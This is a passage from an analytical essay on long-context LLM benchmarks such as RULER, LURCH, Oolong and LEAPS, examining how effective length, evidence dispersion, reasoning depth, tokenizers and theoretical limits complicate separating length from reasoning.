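LWM scores below the fixed mark at every length, although it loses fewer points than Llama 3.1 70B by 128,000 tokens. Its effective length under that rule therefore reflects weakness on short tasks. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM4 both have an effective length of 64,000 tokens under the fixed mark, but Llama scores 16.5 points lower than GLM4 at the next length tested.

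A pass mark also turns small differences in score into large differences in effective length. The GradientAI model scored 85.4% at 32,000 tokens and missed the fixed mark by 0.2 points, which halved its effective length. Under the relative mark, the same model passes at 64,000 tokens by less than 0.1 points. Both margins are smaller than the standard error of a RULER score, which averages 6,500 examples and has a standard error of about 0.4 points even if the examples are independent.

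NoLiMa's base score is biased upward. For each question, Modarressi and colleagues take the best of the results at 250, 500 and 1,000 tokens, and then average these over all questions. A model with an 80% chance of answering any question correctly at any length would get at least one of three independent attempts right 99.2% of the time. The pass mark, 85% of the base score, would then be 84.3%, and the model would fail at every length even though length has no effect on it. The bias is smaller if each result already averages several attempts.

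Effective length also depends on the task as much as on the model. Llama 3.1 70B has an effective length of 64,000 tokens on RULER but only 2,000 on NoLiMa.

Hsieh and colleagues also report two weighted averages, because a pass mark doesn't show how steeply scores fall. One average gives more weight to short texts and the other to long ones. Qwen2 72B ranks fourth of 17 models on the average that favors short texts and ninth on the one that favors long texts. Such an average is useful when its weights match the lengths a user expects.

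### Chance and the choice of scale

LongScore also doesn't correct for guessing, and correcting for it can reverse which of two models seems to hold up better. On a test with four options per question, a model that drops from 90% to 60% loses 33% of its base score, and one that drops from 40% to 30% loses 25%. After subtracting the 25 points that guessing would earn, the first model falls from 65 to 35, a loss of 46%, and the second falls from 15 to 5, a loss of 67%.

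The correction needs care when accuracy is near chance. On 100 questions, the drop from 40% to 30% has a standard error of almost 7 points, so the data are consistent with no loss. The correction also assumes that a model picks at random on questions it can't answer. A model can score below chance if it doesn't choose an option, or if competing text steers it towards a wrong one.

The accuracy expected from random guessing can also change with length. In one 100-LongBench task, the model is given several articles and a summary of one of them, and must identify which article the summary describes. Longer contexts contain more articles, so a model that guessed at random would score 25% with four articles and 1% with 100, which gives a LongScore of −96%.

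The scale used to measure losses matters even when guessing isn't a factor. In another invented example, longer context lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 90% on easy questions and from 60% to 50% on hard ones. The table also gives these losses in log-odds, the scale used in the ProLong regression.

| Questions | Accuracy, short to long | Points lost | Log-odds lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% to 90% | 5 | 0.75 |
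| Hard | 60% to 50% | 10 | 0.41 |

When a longer context lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on easy questions and from 60% to 50% on hard ones, the loss in percentage points is larger on the hard questions. The loss in log-odds is larger on the easy ones, because the odds of a correct answer fall by more than half there (from 19 to 9) and by a third on the hard ones (from 1.5 to 1). A tester who reports that length and difficulty interact therefore has to name the scale.

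The earlier example of a model that gets each step right 99% of the time in a short text and 95% in a long one shows how much the apparent interaction between length and depth can depend on the scale. Length lowered accuracy by 4 points at depth one and 26 at depth eight, which looks like a strong interaction. In log-odds the drops are 1.65 and 1.80, which is hardly any interaction. There is none when the effect is measured as a ratio of −ln(accuracy) values. If errors are independent, −ln(accuracy) is the number of steps multiplied by −ln(accuracy per step), so it is 5.1 times as large for the long text as for the short one at every depth. This last scale fits the example best because it follows from how the errors arise, but testers rarely know how errors arise in a real model.

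Some interactions appear on every scale. If length has no effect on easy questions but lowers accuracy on hard ones, no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the two effects equal.

Kaiser and colleagues report that in 17 of the 22 models tested on CogniLoad, difficulty and length together lowered accuracy more than their separate effects would predict. That prediction depends on the scale on which the effects are added. They found no detectable interaction in GPT-5 or o3, which they considered consistent with these models handling the two demands almost separately. However, they tested GPT-5 on only 1,400 puzzles and the open models on 14,000 each. With a tenth of the data, standard errors are roughly three times as large, so the test could easily have missed an interaction in GPT-5 that it would have detected in an open model.

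### The same text, different token counts

All these corrections use length in tokens, but each model family splits text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer. The word "antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes five tokens for Gemini and nine for early Llama models. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest average numbers of characters per token differed by about 20% to 50% for most kinds, and by 100% for numbers and emoji. At a difference of 50%, a prompt of 64,000 tokens for one model holds as much text as one of 96,000 tokens for another.

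In other languages, token counts can differ far more between tokenizers. *One ruler to measure them all* (2025) cites a Tamil text that takes 128,000 tokens in one OpenAI tokenizer and 33,249 in another. The study compared languages at equal token counts and at equal amounts of content, and in both comparisons models did worse in languages with little training data.

Two benchmarks labeled with the same number of tokens can therefore differ in length. Artificial Analysis (2025) used an older OpenAI tokenizer to measure the document sets of about 100,000 tokens each in its long-context test, while Qin and colleagues measured their texts with a Qwen tokenizer. *GraphNIAH* avoids part of the problem by giving every model the same prompt and limiting its length by the largest of three token counts. A prompt filled with Wikipedia text that has 200,000 tokens by that count has only about 189,000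 for GPT models.

Equal amounts of text are the right basis for choosing a model, since a contract has the same number of words whichever model reads it. Equal token counts are better for studying attention or position, because those mechanisms work on tokens. Comparing one model with itself at two lengths avoids having to choose between the two measures, provided the kind of text stays the same. The kind of text matters because it affects the number of characters per token, which Roberts and colleagues found to be about 25% higher for essays than for technical papers.

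### Measuring the evidence in real documents

Natural documents differ in more than length, and a ratio or pass mark cannot adjust for several differences at once. Qin and colleagues used a regression for this. Their benchmark, LURCH, contains the 6,550 questions from existing collections described earlier, which come from 17 sources. For each question they recorded the context length L and the position of every piece of evidence. If the pieces contain S tokens in total, then

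evidence scope = S / L

For evidence dispersion, they measure the span H, the number of tokens from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. The filler inside the span is H − S tokens and all the filler is L − S tokens, so

evidence dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

In the novel with the boathouse key, L is 150,000 tokens. If the two sentences have 10 tokens each and start at about tokens 15,000 and 135,000, the scope is 20 / 150,000, or 0.013%. The span is about 120,000 tokens, so the dispersion is 0.80. If the sentences were adjacent, the dispersion would be zero.

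The formula uses only the first and last pieces of evidence. Ten facts spread evenly from chapter 3 to chapter 30 have about the same dispersion as nine facts in chapter 3 and one in chapter 30. The formula also gives two adjacent sentences a dispersion of zero wherever they appear, so it cannot account for the effects of position found in padding tests.

Reasoning depth was measured using the solution graphs described earlier. In the median LURCH question, the context has 103,000 tokens and the evidence makes up 0.66% of it. Only 11% of the questions have all their evidence in one block.

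### What the regression found

Four models answered every question three times: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Qin and colleagues averaged the three scores and fitted a logistic regression,

expected score = σ(α_source + α_model + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + β₄x₄)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The four x terms are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, each measured in standard deviations. The α terms give every source and every model its own baseline. This matters because a hard collection may also happen to have long texts. With separate baselines, the β coefficients rely on differences between questions from the same source.

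To make the coefficients comparable, Qin and colleagues calculated how the predicted score changes when one property moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile within a source while the others stay fixed. The last column of the table covers only the nine sources where depth differs between those two percentiles.

| Property | Change in points, all questions | 95% interval | Change in points, nine sources |
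|---|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |

Averaged over all questions, depth appears to matter about as much as length. That average includes the other eight sources, with 47% of the questions, where the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same and the estimated change is therefore zero. Where depth varies, it has the largest estimated effect of the four properties. The ranking of the properties thus depends partly on how much each one varies in the collection, as it did in ProLong.

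The regression can separate the effects of length and depth because their correlation in LURCH is −0.01. In the original ProLong analysis, the two rose together, which made their effects harder to separate.

The effects are small compared with the average score of about 85%, and they hardly help predict how a model will do on a particular question. Knowing only the source of a question reduces the prediction error by 4.5%, and knowing only its length reduces it by 0.6%. Adding scope, dispersion and depth to a regression that already includes source, model and length reduces the error by another 0.58%.

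Qin and colleagues then tested whether length does more harm when another property is high. They added a product term, γ × x_L × x_j, where x_L is the length term and x_j is one of the other properties. The effect of length on the log-odds is then β_L + γx_j, which can grow or shrink with that property. The table shows the change in score when length moves from its 25th to its 75th percentile.

| Other property | Other property low | Other property high | Difference |
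|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −0.75 | −1.64 | −0.90 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.13 | −2.01 | −0.88 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.16 | −1.82 | −0.66 |

Length did more harm when the evidence was broad or widely scattered, but the difference was only 0.88 points. The paper's abstract describes this in strong terms, as a sharp decline for dispersed evidence and relative stability for localised evidence.

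Qin and colleagues also checked whether the interactions came from measuring effects in points rather than log-odds. The logistic curve is steeper for middling scores than for high ones, so even a regression without product terms gives differences in points, but these are only 0.10 to 0.16. The product terms for scope and dispersion were also statistically significant in log-odds, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the interactions.

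The 95% interval for the interaction between length and depth runs from −1.43 to 0.10. It includes both zero and interactions larger than those estimated for scope and dispersion, so LURCH does not settle whether length does more harm to deep reasoning.

### What "longer" means in the regression

In LURCH, scope has length in its denominator, so holding scope fixed while length increases also increases the amount of evidence. If a text of 100,000 tokens has 1,000 tokens of evidence, a text of 200,000 tokens with the same scope has 2,000.

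Logarithms show how the two effects mix. Let b_L and b_C be the effects on the log-odds of doubling length and scope. Since log(S/L) = log S − log L, where the logarithms are to base 2,

b_L log L + b_C log(S/L) = (b_L − b_C) log L + b_C log S

The right-hand side expresses the same regression in terms of length and the amount of evidence. Padding that doubles the length without changing the evidence changes the log-odds by b_L − b_C. In LURCH both effects are negative, so padding should do less harm than the length coefficient alone suggests. If scope has the larger effect per doubling, the regression would predict that padding helps. Subtracting the published coefficients directly won't show which effect is larger per doubling, because each coefficient refers to a standard deviation of its own property.

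The same substitution affects the interaction between length and scope:

γ log L × log(S/L) = γ log L × log S − γ(log L)²

The product term therefore contains the square of log length. If each further doubling of length did less harm, this flattening could appear in the regression as an interaction with scope, even if the amount of evidence made no difference.

In a check that addresses this, Qin and colleagues replaced scope with the number of evidence tokens, a measure that doesn't include length. Length still did more harm when there was more evidence. This supports a real interaction between the two, but it doesn't provide the missing figure for the effect of length at a fixed amount of evidence.

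Dispersion has the same difficulty, and the check did not cover it. Because the evidence is usually a tiny part of the text, dispersion is close to H/L. Doubling a 100,000-token text moves the outermost pieces of evidence 80,000 tokens further apart at a dispersion of 0.8, but only 10,000 at a dispersion of 0.1. Length may hurt performance more when the evidence is scattered simply because the added distance is greater. A regression that used the span in tokens would test this.

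### Uneven sources and uncertain labels

The data are observational because Qin and colleagues chose existing questions and did not lengthen any text. A separate baseline for each source accounts for differences between sources, but not for differences among texts from the same source. Longer financial reports, for example, may come from companies with more complicated accounts, and the regression would then attribute some of the effect of that complexity to length. Qin and colleagues present their results as associations and suggest experiments that change the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed.

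A single source can also produce a pattern that looks general. Questions high in both dispersion and depth scored 8.0 points below the average for their source and model, the worst result for any pairing of two properties. But 62% of these questions come from SciTrek, which requires counting, sorting and comparing across scientific articles. Among questions with high dispersion, those with high depth scored 6.7 points lower than those with low depth. Excluding SciTrek reduced the gap to 0.8 points.

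Other evidence that the effects of these demands add up is only suggestive. Scores on the 164 questions that were moderately high on scope, dispersion and depth were 5.4 points below average, compared with 2.8 points below for the 345 questions that were extreme on one property and not high on the others. The 95% intervals overlap widely.

Greater scope went with higher scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash, by 1.55 points between the 25th and 75th percentiles of scope, but with lower scores for the other three models. The regression assumes that scores rise or fall steadily with the logarithm of scope, which the CogniLoad results give reason to doubt.

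The depth labels are the weakest measurement. The two annotating models gave different depths for roughly a third of the questions, and the rank correlation between their estimates was only 0.48. Most of these differences were a single step, which is a large error when many questions have a depth of one or two. Two people compared the models' graphs for 40 questions, including 20 for which the depths differed. On those 20, one person preferred Gemini's graph 14 times and GPT's three times, while the other expressed a preference only twice. Qin and colleagues used Gemini's graphs throughout.

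Random errors in measuring a property usually pull its estimated effect towards zero. If the two annotators made independent errors of similar size, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that the errors had roughly halved the estimated effect of depth and also weakened its interaction with length. But the errors may not be independent, because both annotators saw the correct answer and followed the same instructions, and mistakes they share don't show up as disagreements.

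## Tasks in which length is part of the reasoning

All the methods so far depend on being able to lengthen a text without changing the reasoning it requires. In some tasks this is impossible, because each added passage adds a step that the answer needs. These tasks are the strongest argument against fully separating length from reasoning. Three kinds of task illustrate the problem.

In a cup game, a ball lies under one of five cups and the text lists swaps, such as cups 2 and 5, then cups 1 and 2. To find the ball, a reader has to apply the swaps in order, and missing one can make the answer wrong. If each swap takes 15 tokens, 1,500 tokens hold 100 swaps and 15,000 hold 1,000. As in ProLong, the length-by-depth table has a cell that can't be filled, because 1,000 swaps don't fit into 1,500 tokens.

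Counting is different because the items can be judged in any order. To find out how many of 500 customer reviews mention a late delivery, a reader has to judge every review, but ten people could take 50 each and add up their counts. The amount of work grows with the length of the text, but the longest chain of steps that depend on one another hardly has to grow.

In pattern learning, more text should help. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player picks rock at random half the time. The share of rock in 25 past games estimates this habit with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and the share in 2,500 games with a standard error of 1 percentage point. No single game is necessary, so evidence scope has no clear value. The longer record supports a better prediction, so a model that predicts the player equally well from both records makes worse use of the longer one, even though its score stays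 constant.

### Why a long search is still a search

Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, argue that researchers should not group tasks by length alone. They describe tasks by scope, the minimum amount of information the answer needs, and by dispersion, how hard that information is to find. Their definition of dispersion is broader than the formula Qin and colleagues later used, because it also covers obscure wording and facts that the text mentions only once.

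Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population requires one easily found snippet, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the syllables in the article requires all of its text, but none of it is hard to find, so only the scope is high. Explaining what makes the city prominent on the world stage is high in both scope and dispersion.

Answering the population question would take only one snippet even if the article were as long as an encyclopedia. A correct answer would show that the model can search a text of that length, but not that it can use all of it. In 2024, Goldman and colleagues found that most long-context tests were high on scope or dispersion, but few were high on both. They rated the tests by their own judgement and accept that retrieval is useful in practice.

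Small-scope tests can require more than retrieval, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. An olympiad problem placed after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare has a tiny scope, but solving it is harder than finding it. Scope and dispersion don't measure reasoning depth, which is why Qin and colleagues added it. The argument also doesn't cover pattern learning, because Goldman and colleagues set aside contexts made of many examples.

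### Counting across every entry

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) is a test with high scope that has been used to evaluate recursive language models. Its synthetic part combines short texts from existing classification datasets, such as spam and non-spam text messages, and each text has a date and a user. The model must determine which label is most common, how many of a user's entries have a given label, or how the labels changed after a certain date. Each entry is easy to classify, and the researchers removed the few that two screening models both misclassified.

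| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

To see which part of the task causes the decline, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside each entry. This raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gains were no more consistent in long texts than in short ones. Misclassification therefore explains little of the decline, which leaves finding the relevant entries and counting them as the remaining explanations.

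The scoring exaggerates the decline on questions that ask for a number. An answer that is off by k earns 0.75ᵏ of the credit. If a label applies to 50 entries in a short text and 800 in a text 16 times as long, a 2% error means being off by 1 in the short text and by 16 in the long one. The first answer earns 75% of the credit and the second 1%, although the relative error is the same.

Some models also gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro hit its output limit while reasoning on 45% of the questions. GPT-5.2 often called the task impossible and attempted only 32% of the questions, getting 52.8% of those right. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, so the older model scored much higher overall. Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show which of the two counts better, because GPT-5.2 may have attempted the easier ones.

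The other part of Oolong uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons for hours. The answers come from fans' records of every dice roll and spell. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether retrieval would be enough by giving GPT-5 a search tool and code instead of the full text. It scored 16 points lower than with the full text on one episode and 18 points lower on two. This supports the argument that such questions require more than retrieval, although the system could take only five steps and its search matched words rather than meanings.

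### LEAPS: tracking states and learning patterns

Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on twelve new datasets. The researchers come from Princeton University and the trading firm Jane Street, which may explain the number of financial tasks. Six datasets test state tracking, in which the model has to work out the result of a long series of changes:

- balls under cups that change places;
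- piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places;
- buy and sell orders in a market;
- machine-learning experiments that run in parallel;
- program files after many edits;
- a list of edits with two in the wrong order.

The other six tasks test pattern learning. The model predicts the moves of rock-paper-scissors players, the moves of top chess players, a conference chair's ranking of papers, two kinds of market movement, and world events.

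The researchers tested all models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and five commercial models on inputs of up to 512,000. For comparison, they ran recall tasks from RULER and HELMET, on which the open models Gemma 4 31B and Kimi Linear scored 99.1% and 98.4% at 128,000 tokens.

On the new tasks, the same two models performed about as well as naive strategies, such as naming random cups or assuming the piles of coins never changed. The table gives average z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a score is above or below the mean for all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

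| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.97 | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.31 | −0.46 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Kimi Linear | −0.15 | −0.36 | 0.41 | −0.31 |
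| Naive strategies | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

State tracking got worse in every model in the table, and some models lost as much as 80% of their 8,000-token performance by 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even the commercial models often did no better than the naive strategies on cups, coins and market orders, although their recall was almost perfect. On the cup game, the models averaged 25.7% across all lengths up to 128,000 tokens, while naming a random cup for each ball would score 20%.

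Yen and colleagues also report that pattern learning eventually declines, after rising in some models at moderate lengths. This would be the more surprising result, since longer inputs contain more examples, but the evidence for it is weaker, especially for the commercial models. The naive strategies' scores also fell by 0.17 between the two lengths, which suggests that the questions became harder. In the ranking task, for example, longer inputs contain more papers to rank. Relative to the naive strategies, Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.87 to 0.95.

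Chance adds to the uncertainty because the commercial models answered only 50 questions per dataset. On the social media market task, which has five options per question, a score based on 50 questions has a standard error of about 6 points. This exceeds the 5.5-point standard deviation used to calculate the z-scores, so this dataset alone can easily shift a model's average z-score across the six tasks by 0.2. The larger declines in some open models, such as Kimi Linear's from 0.41 to −0.31, are better evidence because those models answered 300 questions per dataset.

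### More room to think

Reasoning models had an extra 16,000 tokens for reasoning. Yen and colleagues varied this budget from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at input lengths of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Recall hardly changed, while performance on the new tasks sometimes improved up to a budget of 16,000 tokens and then levelled off. On chess with 128,000-token inputs, performance fell slightly with a larger budget. They concluded that more thinking does not help.

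For state tracking, the test supports a narrower conclusion, because doubling a budget that is still far too small provides little evidence of what a sufficient budget would do. A model that copies out every swap needs about as many reasoning tokens as there are tokens in the input, and even the largest budget was only half the length of the shorter input. One Qwen model ran out of tokens while listing swaps.

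The scores at shorter lengths fit this explanation. Qwen3.5-35B, which writes out its reasoning, had a budget of 16,000 tokens. When the input grew from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, its state-tracking score fell from 0.97 to −0.23. The score of the base version of the same model, which has had no training in reasoning or following instructions, fell only from 0.46 to 0.29.

A better method, copying only the relevant swaps, would have fitted into the budget. The cup game has 100 tables, and the question concerns only one. At 15 tokens per swap, a 128,000-token input contains about 8,500 swaps, of which about 85 are at that table. Copying those takes about 1,300 tokens. But the model first has to find them among 99 times as many similar sentences, so this test of state tracking is also a demanding test of retrieval.

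### What correlations can show

Yen and colleagues argue that their datasets measure several distinct abilities, partly because of how scores correlate across 23 models at 96,000 tokens. Scores on chess, rock-paper-scissors and forecasting world events correlated with one another. So did scores on most of the state-tracking tasks, which also correlated strongly with those on several pattern-learning tasks. Scores on the cup game had low correlations with those on all the other tasks.

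With 23 models, a correlation has a standard error of 0.209 if the true value is zero, so any correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance. Twelve datasets make 66 pairs, and about three of those would fall outside that range by chance. Many of the models also belong to the same family, so they are not independent.

A low correlation can mean that a test is noisy. If half of the variation between models on each of two tests is noise, the tests will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure the same ability. Most models scored close to chance on the cup game, so the differences between their scores are largely noise, and the game's low correlations with other tests are poor evidence that it measures a separate ability. High correlations don't prove that two tests measure one ability, because a larger or better-trained model tends to do better on both.

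An intervention that improves one ability without the other is stronger evidence that the two are separate. Comparing the two versions of Qwen3.5-35B comes close to such a test. At 128,000 tokens, the base version scored 27.9% on GraphWalks and the reasoning version 78.3%, but on state tracking the base version was ahead by 0.73 standard deviations. The same training coincided with a large gain on one long-context task and a loss on others. The loss may come from running out of tokens, in which case it would reflect how the model uses its token budget rather than whether it can track a state.

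### A fixed number of layers

Theory suggests why state tracking in particular should need written steps. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, which makes training fast, but a longer text gets no additional layers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that doesn't grow too fast with the input, if each gate can check whether at least a given number of its inputs are on. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) confirms that essentially all known results for such transformers stay within this class.

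Computing a majority is in TC⁰ because a single majority gate can do it. Simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine is not in TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and most theorists doubt that the two are equal. A table with five cups and three distinct balls is such a machine, with 60 possible arrangements. A theorem by David Barrington implies that tracking five objects as they are shuffled is also outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal.

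Written steps remove the obstacle, because the model can write down the current arrangement, read it back and apply the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but can follow any finite-state machine if the number grows in proportion to the length. For state tracking, a longer input therefore also requires more reasoning tokens.

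These results depend on several assumptions:

- The limit in the 2022 paper holds for transformers whose numbers have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.
- The positive result in the 2023 paper assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design.
- The limit concerns exact solutions to inputs of any size, so a model could still be right for every input that people actually use.

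The last point matters for the cup game because a model can combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on. This takes 7 rounds for 85 swaps and 20 rounds for a million. If each round took a few layers, a model with 100 layers could handle any text that fits its window. The theorem therefore doesn't predict failure at 128,000 tokens, and it doesn't apply to deployed models that write reasoning tokens or run code. Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code for state tracking.

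### How much one part of a text can pass to another

The limit on layers can't explain why models count badly, since counting is in TC⁰. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different limit, on how much information can pass from one part of a text to another.

One theory classifies problems as easy or hard by cutting the text in two at an arbitrary point. The part after the cut can receive a short summary of the part before it, plus a few tokens that attention picks out. The model has to make the summary without knowing what comes later, because a transformer reads each token without seeing the ones that follow. A problem is easy if a fixed amount of this information is enough however long the text is, and hard otherwise.

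Looking up one item is easy because it needs only one token from before the cut. Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros is hard because it requires a running count, which takes more digits as the list grows. Reachability, or whether a path connects two points in a network, is also hard because any connection before the cut might matter.

The two theories disagree about some tasks.

| Task, without written steps | Fixed number of layers | Limited information flow |
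|---|---|---|
| Looking up one item | Solvable | Easy |
| Deciding which of two labels is more common | Solvable | Hard |
| Tracking five shuffled cups | Not solvable for all lengths | Easy |
| Finding whether a path exists in a network | Not solvable for all lengths | Hard |

The cup task is easy in the information-flow theory because describing the current arrangement takes only 6 bits, however many swaps there have been. But "easy" can be misleading, because with 100 tables and a question that comes only at the end, the summary has to describe every table, which takes about 600 bits.

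Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini without letting them write out their reasoning. The models did well on most of the easy problems at every size. On the hard ones, none did better than guessing at a size of 200, which is a very short text by current standards. Similarly, with hotel reviews, models could usually find one negative review among positive ones, but often failed to tell whether most reviews were positive.

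Allowing up to 250 words of written reasoning helped a little. Without this limit, the reasoning models o3 and, to a lesser extent, Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens. This agrees with another of the paper's theorems, that a model can solve any solvable problem in written steps that each need very little information flow, although it may need an impractically large number of them.

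The theorems show how much information a problem requires, but not how much a deployed model can pass on. The experiments support the hypothesis that the limit in real models is small, but the cause is unknown. The theory also assumes that the model has perfect knowledge of positions and unlimited computing power on each side of the cut. A real model has neither, so it can fail on a problem that is easy under those assumptions.

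### Does long-context ability help with short problems?

If a model's ability to handle long contexts is connected to its ability to reason, training one might improve the other. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* that models reason better, even on short problems, when they are made better at handling long contexts. Their evidence is a comparison of existing models and a training experiment.

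The comparison covers eight public reasoning models built from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, four with a context window of 32,000 tokens and four with 128,000. On MATH-500, the short-window group averaged 90.4% and the long-window group 90.8%. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the averages were 43.3% and 49.5%. But AIME scores in the long-window group ranged from 14.7% to 74.7%, and without its best model that group would average 41.0%, below the short-window group. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison is very weak evidence.

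In the training experiment, Yang and colleagues made versions of Llama 3 8B that differed only in the constant that sets how fast the model rotates its position signal. A larger constant can extend the length the model handles. They then trained each version on the same reasoning examples. The retrieval score in the table comes from a needle-in-a-haystack test at 32,000 tokens. The last column averages two training runs, one on shorter examples and one on longer ones.

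| Constant multiplied by | Retrieval score | MATH-500 before training | MATH-500 after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 24.4% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 20.4% | 57.0% |
| 16 | 77.1 | 17.3% | 59.4% |
| 64 | 35.0 | 14.2% | 57.8% |

After training, the version with the best retrieval also reasoned best, scoring 4.6 points higher than the unchanged model. Since the starting model and the training data were the same, this is much better evidence than the comparison of public models. Before training, however, accuracy fell every time the constant grew. Better retrieval at long lengths was therefore associated with larger gains from training, but did not improve reasoning by itself.

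The gains don't follow the retrieval score closely either. Multiplying the constant by 4 raised the retrieval score by less than 4 points but accounted for almost half of the improvement in accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the unchanged model could handle only about 9,000 tokens, while some training examples had up to 16,000 and the model's answers after training averaged 12,000. Multiplying by 4 extended its effective length to 21,000 tokens, enough for both.

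In these tests, short problems still lead to long contexts. The same applies to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with a window of 4,000 tokens. After the researchers slowed its rotation and merged it with a long-context model, it scored 28.0% on AIME after training instead of 15.0%, and its answers were about three times as long. On short science questions from MMLU, multiplying Llama's constant by 16 raised accuracy after training from 71.1% to 74.3%. A model trained on long reasoning may write thousands of tokens even on these short questions. To show that long-context ability helps with reasoning itself, a tester would have to find the same gain with answers limited to, say, 1,000 tokens.

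### The case for a limited separation

The opposing view is that length and reasoning can be usefully separated even if they aren't independent in general. A tester only has to name a task, state what changes and what stays the same, and report the difference. Several of these studies have done this. Writing the labels into Oolong separated classification from counting. In the LEAPS coin game, 10% of the moves are normally swaps and the rest are additions or removals. Raising the share of swaps to 90% at the same length lowered some scores on short inputs by as much as half, which shows that the kind of step matters even when length doesn't change. Qin and colleagues made a similar comparison with natural texts, using regression to hold the other properties fixed.

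Even the cup game allows such comparisons, because most of the swaps in LEAPS happen at tables that the question doesn't mention. At 15 tokens per swap, a tester could generate all four of these versions:

| Version | Length | All swaps | Swaps at the table in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text, few relevant swaps | 8,000 tokens | 530 | 5 |
| Long text, few relevant swaps | 128,000 tokens | 8,500 | 5 |
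| Short text, many relevant swaps | 8,000 tokens | 530 | 85 |
| Long text, many relevant swaps | 128,000 tokens | 8,500 | 85 |

LEAPS compares the first row with the last, so its results combine the effects of both changes. Comparing the first two rows would isolate the effect of adding competing text to a fixed problem, and comparing the first with the third would isolate the effect of adding steps at a fixed length.

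This doesn't work if the game has only one table, because every swap is then relevant and 8,500 of them can't fit into 8,000 tokens. A tester could still measure the effect of replacing prose with more steps by comparing results on 530 swaps spread through 128,000 tokens of prose with results on 8,500 swaps in a text of the same length.
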